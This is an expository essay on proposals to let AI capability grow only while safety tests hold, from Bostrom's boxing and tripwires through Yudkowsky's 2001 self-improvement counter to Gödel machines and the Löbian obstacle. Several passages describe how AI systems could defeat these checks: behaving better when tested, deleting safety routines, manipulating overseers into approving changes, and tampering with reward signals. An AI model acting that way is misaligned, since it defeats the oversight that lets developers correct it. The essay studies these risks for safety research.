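# Letting AI capability grow only while safety holds: the proposals and how they would measure safety

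## What it means to make capability growth conditional on safety

Since 2001, AI safety researchers have proposed that developers let an AI system become more capable only while it passes a safety test. The early proposals concerned a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code. The recent ones include company policies for deciding whether to train or release the next model. All of these proposals allow a step from one system to the next only if the new system meets a standard on some measure of safety.

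Capability here means what a system can do, as shown by the tasks it completes, not what it tends or aims to do. A model may be able to write working malware but never do so unasked, and testing for that ability will not show whether the model is inclined to use it.

A rule that makes capability growth conditional on safety has four parts. The *step* is whatever makes the system more capable: self-modification (a change the system makes to its own code, parameters, prompts or tools), a training run, a new model, or the release of an existing model to more people or with more powers. The *safety measure* is the evidence about the successor (the system that results from the step), such as a count of failures in tests, a mathematical proof or a committee's judgement. The *standard* is the threshold this evidence must meet. The measure and standard together form a gate that determines whether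 the step is accepted. The *response* is what the developer does when the evidence falls short, for instance discarding the successor and keeping the old system, or holding the successor back for more safety work and a second test. A policy that has a measure and a standard but no response only requires the developer to report results.

### Absolute and relative standards

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that does office work, and measures safety by counting how many of 1,000 test tasks the agent exceeds its permissions in. The current agent oversteps in 4 tasks. The company trains a successor that can finish harder jobs, and it oversteps in 7. The successor passes an absolute standard of at most 10 but fails a relative standard that requires it to be no worse than its predecessor. If the old agent had overstepped in 25 tasks and the new one in 18, the successor would pass the relative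 standard and fail the absolute one.

If *r* is the measured failure rate, the absolute standard requires *r*(new) ≤ *c* for some fixed *c*, and the relative standard requires *r*(new) ≤ *r*(old) + *ε*, where *ε* is the increase the company tolerates at each step. A relative standard can allow a high failure rate if the starting model already had one, and if *ε* is above zero, the tolerated increases can add up over many steps. An absolute standard avoids both problems, but someone has to decide what failure rate is acceptable.

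Whether a new agent counts as safer also depends on whether failures are counted per task or in total. Suppose the old agent handles 10,000 tasks a day and oversteps on 4 of every 1,000, or 40 a day. A successor that oversteps on only 3 of every 1,000 passes both standards. But if customers find it more useful and give it 50,000 tasks a day, it will overstep 150 times a day and do more damage in total, even if its mistakes are no worse. Harder jobs may also leave room for worse mistakes.

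Both standards let capability rise without limit as long as the evidence keeps up. Under a fixed ceiling, the company might decide never to build an agent that can complete, unaided, a job that would take a person more than a day, however well the agent behaves in tests. Under a moving bound, the permitted level of capability depends on how good the available safety methods are. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, gives a simple model of the moving bound in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). Each developer has a "capability frontier", the most powerful systems it has built or deployed, and a "safety range", the most powerful systems it can build or deploy safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range while safety research expands the range. Power here includes the access and tools that people give a system, so a wider release can move the frontier without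 new training. Carlsmith concedes that a single scale of capability is a simplification, but he thinks the model still applies to many kinds of capability, where the aim is to stay out of the unsafe regions. The model also works for any chosen safety standard, such as a given probability of failure.

Some advocates of slowing AI down would set a very strict standard, requiring formal proof or a very broad consensus before development resumes. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), objects that delay also does harm. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, roughly 0.75%, and he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. Suppose that a safe superintelligence (a system far beyond human ability in nearly every field) would remove both dangers completely, an assumption that favors speed.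 Another year of delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on which danger one counts. Carlsmith expects safety research to achieve that reduction easily for some years, though maybe not for decades.

The argument depends on how fast the risk is falling, so a very high initial risk does not by itself justify a long wait. Carlsmith reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, counting only the interests of people now alive, reached a tighter limit in 2026, a slowdown of perhaps a few years at most. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will accept more delay. Either way, a pass mark that ignores what is lost by waiting could be too high as well as too low.

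### Recursive self-improvement and the order of events

The worry behind these proposals goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, which could do the same, and so on, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". Good thought such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

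The modern name for the process is recursive self-improvement, which means self-modification that also makes the system better at making further improvements. A program that tunes itself to run 10% faster has improved itself once. If the change also makes it better at finding the next change, the gains can compound. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked how people might set initial conditions that let them survive such an explosion. According to *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), he models its speed as "optimization power", the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it further. Bostrom's "crossover point" comes when the system, rather than its developers, supplies most of that effort. People can pause the work to run a test until the system reaches that point. The effort then grows with the system's own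 ability. If the effort is proportional to ability and the difficulty stays constant, ability grows exponentially, leaving less and less time to test each step.

Not everyone expected this, and Brundage's review collects the doubts of the time. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for many separate mental skills, so no single project could raise it far faster than the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology makes it progress faster. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that growing complexity might become a barrier to progress. If they are right, a gate has more time to work, and a mistake at one step is easier to correct at the next. There is still a case for testing each step, but less depends on any single test.

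A decade later, parts of this process exist. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and distinguishes two kinds of improvement that the literature tends to conflate. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator, as when a model revises its code until the tests pass. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria or the process by which it improves. Nearly all the papers were about the bounded kind, mostly with a person still auditing the results. However, the survey covers companies' internal work only where they have published it, and that work is the furthest along. It cites Anthropic's report that, as of May 2026, the company's model Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged, while choosing which research problems to pursue remained the bottleneck.

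Recursive self-improvement is why the order of capability and safety matters. With most technologies, engineers can add safeguards after the first failures. Bostrom argued that any method of control has to be in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards the system may hold a decisive advantage over the people who want to correct it. *Superintelligence 20* (2015), part of Katja Grace's reading guide to Bostrom's book, describes the opposite difficulty, which is that a system that is too simple cannot represent human values, so nobody can instil them yet. Developers cannot solve this by leaving the system switched off until it is clever enough, since it probably has to run for a while and learn about the world before it has the concepts. That leaves a period when the system understands enough to take on the right values but cannot yet resist.

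Bostrom also proposed a principle for whole fields, "differential technological development", which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Brundage agreed with it but complained that Bostrom's book gave little guidance on which technologies to favour, or how. The conditional rule is narrower, and it is easier to act on because a developer that tests each successor before going further does not need to forecast the order in which technologies will arrive.

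### Capability control and motivation selection

Bostrom sorted the ways of keeping an advanced system safe into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. The EA Forum entry *Motivation selection method* lists four kinds of motivation selection: direct specification (writing down the goals or rules), domesticity (giving the system modest, limited goals), indirect normativity (giving it a procedure for working out the right values) and augmentation (starting with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and making it more capable).

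John Danaher described four kinds of capability control in a 2014 summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). One of them, boxing, puts barriers around the system. A physical box removes robot arms and network connections, but it would also need shielding, because a machine might still send radio signals by shuffling electrons inside its processor. An informational box restricts what goes in and out, at the extreme to typed questions with yes-or-no answers. Bostrom doubted that any box would be secure, because each needs a human gatekeeper, whom a clever system could manipulate.

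Incentive methods give an AI system reasons to cooperate. In the most detailed version, the system values only tokens, which are secret number sequences that its developers hand out one at a time. The first token is worth 99% of all the value the system could ever obtain, the next is worth 99% of what remains, and so on. Anything the system might win through a long-range plot is therefore worth only about a hundredth as much as the next token. If the system believes that disobedience carries at least a 2% risk of losing that token, and obedience less than 1%, it should obey. But the scheme depends on the system trusting its developers. If it came to fear that they might make a mistake or lose power, it could take precautions that might be dangerous. The developers must also be able to tell good work from bad.

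Stunting means giving an AI system slower hardware, less memory or a narrower range of data. Too much stunting reduces the system to ordinary software, while a system stunted too little can overcome these limits, perhaps by inferring a great deal from the little data it has.

Tripwires, which are automatic checks that stop a project when a danger sign appears, come closest to the conditional rule. Bostrom distinguished checks on behaviour (an attempt to breach the box), on ability (a new skill, unusually fast improvement, or a skill near some threshold) and on content (a change in how the system represents its final values). An ability tripwire is in effect a ceiling, since it triggers on capability alone. A content tripwire checks something closer to the system's aims. Bostrom thought tripwires could fail because the system finds a way round them, or because developers who are tired of being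 interrupted weaken them. The second failure doesn't depend on how clever the system is, since the test works but people don't carry out the response.

He regarded capability control as a short-term measure. Grace's earlier instalment, *Superintelligence 13* (2014), explains why. Boxes, stunting and tripwires stall a superintelligence without giving anyone a safe way to use it fully, and a less careful project can overtake in the meantime. She added that this may be too pessimistic, because a controlled system might still be nearly as useful as one that shares human goals, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation. Many of the staged proposals since then rest on that hope. They are a form of capability control because they hold capability back, but the evidence they require before allowing the next step can be evidence about the system's motives.

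### Progress, evaluation and restraint

Carlsmith's 2025 essay instead divides the work into three abilities a civilisation needs. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how risky a given development is. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. He compares the situation to exploring a dark cave where slime releases poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

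The conditional rule requires developers to stop increasing capability when a system fails its safety evaluation. It does not by itself make the next system safer. If safety research stalls, a working rule keeps development paused, and the pressure to resume anyway will grow. Carlsmith therefore prefers restraint that applies again at each new level of capability, with standards that a developer can realistically meet, to a single long pause after which the race resumes as before. He works at Anthropic, which has a policy of this type, but he writes in a personal capacity.

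A developer that stops alone can use any lead it has for safety work, but only while the lead lasts, and if it drops out, its rivals go on taking the risk. In Carlsmith's example of two countries, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the other country rushes, you have reason to rush too, since 50% is better than 60%. If it holds back, rushing raises the danger from 10% to 50%, so holding back can be the better choice even without a treaty to enforce it. Restraint can therefore be stable once both sides expect it. He adds that this fails if one side does not believe in the risk, which is quite likely in practice. Within a country, he would have the law forbid a company to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear safety standards.

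### Why the measure carries the weight

The rule works only if the measure of safety is accurate. A developer may have a sensible standard and fully intend to stop if a system fails it, yet still go ahead with a dangerous successor because the test missed the danger. In the office agent example, the successor might behave better when it can tell that it is in a test, overstepping in 3 of the 1,000 test tasks but in 30 of every 1,000 real ones. It would then pass both the absolute standard of 10 and the relative standard of 4, and the company could go ahead without breaking the rule.

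Two agents with the same true failure rate of 5.5 per 1,000 would, by chance alone, differ by at least 3 failures a little under half the time. That is the gap between 4 and 7 in the example, so the relative standard there would reject many harmless successors and accept some worse ones unless the company ran far more tests. Using the gate constantly would also create more opportunities for wrong decisions.

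In their survey of self-improvement, Chen and colleagues point out that a system gets "better" only according to some evaluator. Researchers have demonstrated stronger improvement where the evaluator is stronger, and evaluators range from formal proof checkers, the strongest, to a model's unaided opinion of itself. Self-training works where a machine can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and gets worse where it cannot. Whether a system is "safe enough" is mostly something a machine cannot check. They also found that measuring self-improvement well enough for governance was the most neglected part of the field.

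Measuring capability is easier than measuring safety, and many schemes do that instead, requiring stricter safeguards at each higher tier of capability. *The Checklist*, an essay that plans for such tiers, acknowledges that this approach assumes risk and capability rise together fairly predictably. If a system becomes dangerous at a lower level of capability than its developer expected, the stricter safeguards will not be in place when they are needed.

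Using the same tests many times also creates selection pressure that undermines them. A developer that adjusts each failed model until it passes may end up with a safe model, or with one whose faults the tests miss. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, which argues for trial and error with several independent checks, or "bumpers", acknowledges this problem and adds that some misaligned systems would actively try to subvert the checks. The post still predicts that half a dozen bumpers could stop any model in the relevant range from defeating all of them at once, but does not claim this is guaranteed.

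## Yudkowsky's controlled ascent of 2001: a counter that halts self-improvement

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early and unusually concrete version of the conditional rule in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). He was then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he was trying to work out how to design an AI that stays benevolent, or "Friendly", however capable it becomes. Most of the book is about the system's goals, but a section near the end deals with an emergency in which the system starts improving itself very fast before its developers have finished work on those goals.

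He called such a jump a "hard takeoff". The point at which one becomes possible depends on how much computing power the system has and how good it is at rewriting its own code. Neither depends on how much safety work has gone into the system. If two teams run the same program and one has ten times the hardware, that team's program may take off first, even though both programs contain the same safety work.

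Yudkowsky argues that slow progress in AI makes this worse. Computers get faster while researchers struggle, so the first crude self-improving program that works will have computing power to spare. It can then take off at a lower level of intelligence, when it probably understands less of what its developers have tried to teach it, and it will improve faster once it starts.

Yudkowsky complained that nobody had taken even the early, tiny version of this risk seriously. His example was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that improved its own heuristics (rules of thumb for finding good ideas). Eurisko was a new kind of system when Lenat switched it on, and the only safeguard was that a takeoff turned out to be impossible. In contrast, Manhattan Project physicists wrote a paper to check that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. They had reportedly put the chance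 at three in a million.

### How the counter works

His remedy was a "controlled ascent", in which the system holds off further self-improvement until the safety work has caught up. In a primitive system this takes only ordinary programming. One module counts improvements, such as creating a heuristic, refining one, or successfully adjusting a parameter, and a second module compares the count with a limit. If the system makes about 1,000 improvements on a normal day, the limit might be 50,000 in 24 hours. When the count reaches the limit, the program pages its programmers, saves its state and shuts down.

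The second module runs its check every time an improvement registers, since comparing two numbers takes almost no computation. Yudkowsky rejected an hourly check because a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour. A system that began making 1,000 improvements a second would pass 50,000 in under a minute and might have made over three million by the next hourly check.

He then proposed a more general version, which limits the number of improvements that no programmer has validated, however long they take to build up. A programmer presses a switch or types a command to validate all improvements made up to half an hour ago, and those no longer count toward the limit. A team that does this at the end of each working day should never trip the limit. If the system is making 10,000 improvements an hour and the programmers watching it see no reason to slow it down, they can keep validating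 and let it run at full speed.

Yudkowsky also decided that an immediate shutdown was too extreme. In the revised scheme, the programmers get a preliminary alert at 10,000 unvalidated improvements. At 50,000, the system stops pursuing self-improvement but stays on. Some learning may continue automatically and raise the count further. If it reaches 51,000, the system saves its state and shuts down.

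### Two weeks without a programmer

Yudkowsky's own test case is the whole team going on holiday for two weeks. At the normal rate, the system makes 14,000 improvements while they are away. The preliminary alert goes out at the end of the tenth day, and nothing else happens. When the programmers return, they inspect the system and validate it, which resets the count to zero.

Now suppose that the rate doubles every three days. The system makes 3,000 improvements in the first three days, 6,000 in the next three, then 12,000, then 24,000. The alert goes out early on day 7. By the end of day 12 the count stands at 45,000. At the new rate of 16,000 improvements a day, it reaches 50,000 about seven and a half hours into day 13, and self-improvement stops. The programmers come back to a system that has changed a good deal but has not kept doubling its rate of improvement.

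The original limit of 50,000 improvements in 24 hours would have missed this. Even on the last day of the holiday, the system would have made only 16,000 improvements. Over the fortnight it would have made 77,000, or eleven weeks of normal growth, without triggering an alarm. Counting improvements since the last validation catches slow accumulation as well as sudden jumps.

Yudkowsky expected nearly every alarm to be false, because a steep climb may level off without becoming a takeoff. He still thought programmers should want to be present during a steep climb, so that a system left running overnight wouldn't be unrecognizable in the morning. Pausing the system would also let them make a set of coordinated changes without it changing in the meantime. He recommended the counter for every recursively self-improving system, even if its developers weren't trying to build a general intelligence.

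### Slowing down as the system's own goal

This kind of counter suits a program that cannot understand its own code. A more mature system might notice that something had switched off its self-improvement and treat this as a fault to repair. Yudkowsky imagined it thinking, "Hey, something shut me down for eight hours!" He argued that once a system is that mature, a safeguard works only with its consent, so the system must itself have a reason to slow down.

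He based that reason on the system's fallibility. A Friendly system values self-improvement because it expects to do more good once improved. But growth without outside guidance could corrupt its goals, and the risk rises as unguided growth accumulates. When growth gets too far ahead of guidance, further growth is therefore expected to do more harm than good. The system then keeps the improvements it has made, stops seeking new ones, and calls the programmers.

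The book illustrates this change with numbers. Below the limit, an increment of long-term growth might be worth +1,000 to the system. Past 50,000 unvalidated improvements it is worth −100, and past 51,000 it is worth −10,000. The −100 penalty stops the system from pursuing growth for its own sake, but a task worth 500 that happened to teach it something would still be worth doing. At −10,000, almost no task would be worth doing, so the system goes into stasis until the programmers arrive.

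Yudkowsky argued that a Friendly AI would accept such a limit if it thought about itself in the third person. It would probably agree that some other AI, new and untested, should have safeguards, and if it has no bias in its own favour, it should reach the same conclusion about itself. A safeguard that slightly hampers a sound system but greatly hampers a corrupted one is worth having whenever corruption is reasonably likely.

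For systems of middling maturity, he combined the two approaches. The system has a goal of ceasing to improve at 50,000 and a goal of shutting down at 51,000. If it fails to act on these goals, an emergency shutdown in ordinary code, which the programmers keep secret from the system, triggers at 51,050. Yudkowsky allowed this secret only if the programmers could justify it to a later version that discovered it. That version would have to agree that its predecessor was unreliable enough to need a hidden backup, or at least accept that the programmers had made an honest mistake.

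Unlike the bare counter, a system with the goal may also notice and report improvements accumulating in obscure parts of itself that neither the counter nor the programmers have detected, if it understands that the programmers' oversight keeps its growth safe.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI whose goals have already gone wrong probably won't obey rules of this type, and that one still Friendly enough to obey them may not need them. He thought they were mainly useful for letting people and a sound system prepare together against later failure, for instance by copying the system's thoughts to storage it cannot alter. The hidden shutdown also guards against later failure, since it does not depend on the system's goals staying intact.

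### What a validation certifies

The counter measures how much the system has grown since a person last approved it, not whether it is safe. A system that makes 60,000 trivial parameter adjustments between approvals will trip the limit, but 300 improvements will not, even if one of them leads the system to disregard its programmers' corrections. It is also unclear what counts as one improvement, since a modern training run that adjusts billions of parameters could count as one or as billions.

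A programmer judges whether the system is safe when pressing the switch. Yudkowsky described the message this sends as "We've been watching and you still looked OK as of half an hour ago." His scheme specifies the response in detail, down to the last 50 improvements, but it sets no test for the system to pass first and leaves the safety measure and its standard to whoever is on duty. At 10,000 improvements an hour, a person reviewing each one would have about a third of a second, so in practice the validation would rest on a general impression of the system's behaviour.

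The computer scientist Bill Hibbard found a similar gap in the institute's wider design recommendations, though he was not writing about the counter. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) objected that the recommendations set no rigorous standard for words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken". They left programmers or the AI itself to decide what these words meant, so a wealthy company or government could define them to suit its own interests. He also argued that Yudkowsky's full definition of Friendliness requires detailed knowledge of most human minds, so only a superintelligence could apply it. If that is right, programmers validating an early system cannot check it against the definition and must use some rougher standard, which the book does not supply. Hibbard wanted a government agency to monitor AI development and enforce regulations.

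The counter still has some value because it makes a person inspect the system before it has changed beyond recognition. AI developers later built a similar trigger into their own rules, which call for new tests after a set amount of growth. But the counter does not help the person see what has gone wrong.

### Where Yudkowsky expected it to fail

Yudkowsky called the programmed version a "makeshift safeguard" and listed several ways it could fail. Because it counts improvements without measuring how good each one is, it would miss a takeoff made of a few very good ones. It would also miss a system that reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. He accepted these gaps because he estimated that the simple version gave 90% of the possible benefit for 10% of the effort.

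The system might also delete the counter by mistake. Code that comes without an explanation the system can understand looks like a bug, and a program that is rewriting itself may remove it. Yudkowsky relied on a low limit to prevent this. A primitive system would probably not reach the point of rewriting all its source code within fifty normal days' worth of change, so the programmers would have a good chance to add an explanation the next morning before restarting it.

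If the system is shut down, the programmers must finish the safety work without its help before they can safely restart it. Yudkowsky therefore preferred a system that keeps running but does not improve itself. Yet a system that can work out on its own why it should slow down probably already has the goal structure to survive a fast takeoff, in which case the delay adds little. He concluded that a less developed system could still be useful here if it treated its programmers' statements as evidence about what its goals should be. It could then accept their reason for the pause even if it could not have worked out that reason itself.

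Delay also has a natural limit, which Yudkowsky called the "Bayesian Boundary". This is the point at which the system understands its programmers well enough to predict everything they would say. Waiting to hear it then gives the system no new information. A system with sound goals will act on the corrections they would have made for good reasons, including changes to its own code, but the programmers can no longer repair badly built goals by talking to the system. To stop a system from ending the wait too early, Yudkowsky would have programmers teach it that their guidance is too uncertain for it to simulate.

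Even before that boundary, Yudkowsky did not think developers could wait indefinitely. A Friendly system would have no reason to accept a permanent delay, or repeated temporary delays caused only by the programmers losing their nerve. The time available might also depend on whether the public would panic if it learned what was happening. Ideally, the programmers would reach a point where further work would not noticeably improve the odds and no feasible test could be expected to reveal a remaining catastrophic error. Short of that, he wrote, "I would be dreadfully, dreadfully nervous during a controlled ascent."

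### One step in advance

The counter is for emergencies. For ordinary development, the book ties safety work to what the system can do. Yudkowsky recommended that a commercial project with a serious chance of reaching superhuman AI build each structural safety feature "one step in advance" of the stage at which further programmer-guided growth would require it.

Before a system becomes able to resist changes to its goals, it should already treat those goals as possibly mistaken and its programmers as a source of evidence about the right ones. Before it can understand its own design, it needs to be able to represent the idea that the design is wrong. Otherwise it could question particular goals but not the machinery it uses to judge them. A company could settle for teaching the system the 10% of the content about good conduct that provides 90% of the benefit, but this allowance does not extend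 to the structure that handles the content.

Yudkowsky thought non-profit projects such as his own should go further and build the features two or more steps early, including the last 10% that takes most of the effort. Companies had less freedom. For example, a customer might not want a data-mining program that argues with the chief executive about layoffs. A company's main aim was to let later developers add safety features without starting again.

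This guideline is easier to check than a programmer's general impression, since a reviewer can check that a named feature is present before the system reaches a named ability. But it assumes that development passes through these stages in a foreseeable order and slowly enough to act on, and Yudkowsky's premise about takeoff calls that assumption into question. He acknowledged that a company following the guideline could find itself in a hard takeoff with much work still to do, and that a controlled ascent short enough to avoid social upheaval might then be impossible.

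### From counting changes to guaranteeing them

By 2008 Yudkowsky was asking for much stronger assurance. *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a blog post that lists his positions without defending them, describes the default outcome as a system that improves itself haphazardly. Each change makes the system more capable, but some may shift its values slightly. Eventually it becomes clever enough to guarantee that its values survive further changes, and from then on it preserves whatever values it has by then. To avoid this, he wanted techniques that would let a system modify itself a billion times in a row without losing the guarantee that its values are intact, and he wrote that testing is not sufficient.

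That number is so large that a programmer's validation would no longer be enough. A billion changes in batches of 50,000 would need 20,000 validations, and each could miss something. If every change independently carried a one-in-a-million risk of corrupting the system's values, about a thousand would do so. Keeping the total risk below 1% would require a risk of about one in a hundred billion per change, which no realistic amount of testing could show. Attempts to prove such guarantees mathematically became a separate research programme.

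Others thought guarantees were unattainable and stayed closer to the 2001 idea. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, proposed that the early stages of recursive self-improvement should go slowly and with close human involvement. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, can handle roughly the full range of problems people can.) They gave no count or threshold. Like Yudkowsky's second version, their proposal depends on the system having a strong built-in motive to consult others before it changes itself. They claimed only that this would make a bad outcome less likely.

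Yudkowsky later objected to relying on a brake alone. *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement*, a page he last edited in 2016 on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, agrees that the first AGIs should probably not improve themselves as fast as they can. But almost any goal gives a system a reason to become more capable. Omohundro (2008) had made the same point, arguing that changes to oneself are especially valuable because their benefits last. So if developers simply block self-improvement, a capable system will by default search for ways past the block. If they have no other safeguard, safety depends on their having thought of every way around it.

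Developers can expose this dependence with Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, by asking whether the result would be a disaster if the system suddenly knew everything and could do anything. A system would fail the test if only a counter kept it from improving itself.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, argued that a system that rewrites its own code would tend to leave a safety routine out of its next version if it were indifferent to the routine. Indifference is therefore nearly as bad as opposition, and the system needs some positive reason to copy the routine across. The argument generalises his worry in 2001 that a program might delete the counter as a bug.

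None of this rules out the counter as a backup. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* separates measures that make a system want the right thing from measures that try to stop it from succeeding at the wrong one, and recommends the second kind only as a fallback. The 2001 scheme already follows that order, since the system's own goals trigger at 50,000 and 51,000 and the hidden shutdown triggers at 51,050. The argument also doesn't apply to programs too simple to look for a way around the counter, and Yudkowsky first designed it for such programs.

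The goal of slowing down could also go wrong in a capable system, though. Because growth is worth +1,000 after a validation and −100 without one, the system has a reason to get the switch pressed, and might show the programmers whatever makes them likely to press it. Under the 2001 design, it should recognize that approval won by deceit provides no real guidance, and a separate rule forbids it to mislead them. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* describes how hard it is to make similar reasoning hold for an off switch. A system with the goal of keeping the switch may still have a reason to avoid its use. If it agrees to be switched off whenever people want that, it has a reason to influence what they want. Blocking the incentive in one place tends to make it reappear elsewhere, and Arbital lists finding a general solution as a major open problem.

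## Self-modification allowed only when the goals are shown to survive

Programmers cannot inspect a billion changes one by one, so some researchers have designed systems that check their own changes. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher at the Swiss institute IDSIA, proposed the strictest design in *Gödel Machines* (2003). His program may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that approves rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. The name honours the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a formal system can contain statements about itself. Schmidhuber wanted to build the best possible general problem solver and was not writing about safety, but his machine is a clear example of requiring proof before a system can change itself.

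### How a Gödel machine approves a rewrite

The machine begins with two programs. One interacts with the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, looks for better software. The developers also supply a utility function *u*, a formula that assigns a value to every situation the machine could be in. Schmidhuber usually chooses the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

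The proof searcher starts from axioms, which are statements it can use without proof. They describe the machine's initial software, its utility function, how each hardware instruction changes the memory, what resources each action uses, and how the environment may respond. A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as some programs can print their own source code.

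From these axioms the searcher generates replacement programs and tries to prove a "target theorem" about each one:

*u*(switch at time *t*) > *u*(do not switch at time *t*, and go on searching)

If the proof searcher finds a proof, a small routine checks that there is still time to switch at *t* and then hands control to the replacement. The replacement can overwrite nearly everything in memory, including the proof searcher.

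The right-hand side includes the current program's performance and the chance that further searching will find a better rewrite. Suppose a rewrite available now would add 10 points of utility but rule out another worth 50, which the machine could expect to find if it waited an hour. Waiting then has the higher expected utility, so the target theorem about the first rewrite is false, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. Schmidhuber used this to show that adopting a proven rewrite always beats waiting for another, given the machine's axioms, utility function and search method. When readers asked what would stop a later rewrite from doing damage, he answered that the proof for the first rewrite must already take into account all the later ones it leads to.

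A looser version also lets the machine switch when the replacement is provably no worse. This is a relative standard that allows no decline from the current version, measured by expected utility rather than a failure rate.

### What the proof protects

The utility function has some protection because every rewrite must score well by it. Schmidhuber lets the machine change even this function, but only if it can prove that the change is better by the old one. For instance, a machine might replace a formula that takes an hour to evaluate with a quick approximation if it can prove that the time saved earns more of the original utility than the approximation loses.

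Nothing else has that protection. Suppose the office agent's developers add a routine that makes it ask before using a permission it may not have. Waiting for answers means the agent finishes 30 fewer tasks a day. If *u* only gives one point per finished task, there is a short proof that deleting the routine gains 30 points a day, and a Gödel machine that found this proof would delete the routine. If *u* also takes away 50 points for each unauthorized act, and the axioms imply four such acts a day without the routine, then deleting the routine would gain 30 points a day but lose 200, so the machine would keep it. The developers have to work out what each safeguard is for and write that into the formula before they switch the machine on.

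The machine can even remove the proof requirement. Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment where it gets the most reward by repeating one action as fast as possible. There it may delete its proof searcher, because searching wastes time.

The formula can also fail to capture what its developers meant. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever a certain input reads "11". People might send that signal when they are pleased with the machine's work, but the axiom adds the reward no matter what causes the signal. If the machine could make its surroundings send "11" constantly, a proof that it should do so would be correct.

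A valid proof can also rest on a false axiom. If the axioms wrongly describe a sensor as perfectly reliable, the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber acknowledges that real hardware makes errors and suggests a probabilistic version, in which a theorem holds only with some stated probability. This is more realistic, but it gives up the certainty that made proof attractive.

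The proof requirement also applies only to rewrites. The software that interacts with the world needs no proof before it acts, and if it is a learning algorithm, its behaviour can change a great deal without any check by the proof searcher. It could even write a second AI system and start it on another computer.

### The cost of finding proofs

Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine will therefore miss some real improvements, however much computing power it has. Schmidhuber was not troubled by this, and wrote that where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". This seems too dismissive, since engineers constantly adopt improvements based on tests, without proof that they will help.

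Time is the more practical limit. The initial searcher tries proof-writing programs and spends most of its time on short ones. In a language with 10 instructions, a program 30 instructions long gets about 10⁻³⁰ of that time. If the program needs a million steps to write its proof, the search takes about 10³⁶ steps, or roughly 30 billion years at 10¹⁸ steps a second. Schmidhuber expected the machine to speed up its own searcher and reuse methods that had worked, but the slow initial searcher has to find the first proofs.

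Some rewrites are easy to justify by proof. If the machine will run for a long time, doubling the speed of a subroutine is clearly worth the moment it takes to install, and the searcher can prove which utility is larger without computing either. A rewrite that changes how the machine makes decisions is much harder to assess, because its value depends on every decision the new software will make.

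### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) examined that harder case in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They called an agent "tiling" if it will approve a successor much like itself, with similar goals, which will approve another in turn, repeating like tiles on a floor. They found that the most straightforward design cannot do this.

Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and its goal is to keep a tank from ever overflowing. It reasons in a formal theory *T*, a set of axioms and inference rules strong enough for arithmetic, and opens a valve only if *T* proves that opening it is safe. The agent is considering a faster successor that would follow the same rule with the same theory.

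The agent cannot check the successor's actions in advance, because the reason to build a better successor is that it will find plans the agent has not found. The agent therefore has to argue in general terms:

1. The successor will open a valve only if *T* proves that opening it is safe.
2. If *T* proves that opening a valve is safe, then opening it is safe.
3. So any valve the successor opens will be safe to open.

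Line 1 follows from the successor's code. The agent relies on *T*'s proofs all the time, but to use line 2 in a proof, it needs *T* itself to prove "if *T* proves *p*, then *p*" for every statement *p* of this kind. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that *T* can prove this for a given *p* only when it already proves *p*.

Write □*p* for "*T* proves *p*", and suppose that *T* proves □*p* → *p*. Löb's argument then goes as follows:

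1. Gödel's method of self-reference yields a sentence *s* that *T* proves equivalent to □*s* → *p*. Roughly, *s* means "if *T* proves this sentence, then *p*".
2. Suppose that *T* proves *s*. Then it proves □*s* → *p*, which is equivalent to *s*. It also proves □*s*, because it can check its own proof of *s*. Together these give a proof of *p*. *T* can follow this reasoning too, so *T* proves □*s* → □*p*.
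3. *T* also proves □*p* → *p*, by assumption, so it proves □*s* → *p*.
4. That is equivalent to *s*, so *T* proves *s*.
5. *T* can check this proof, so it proves □*s*. With step 3, *T* proves *p*.

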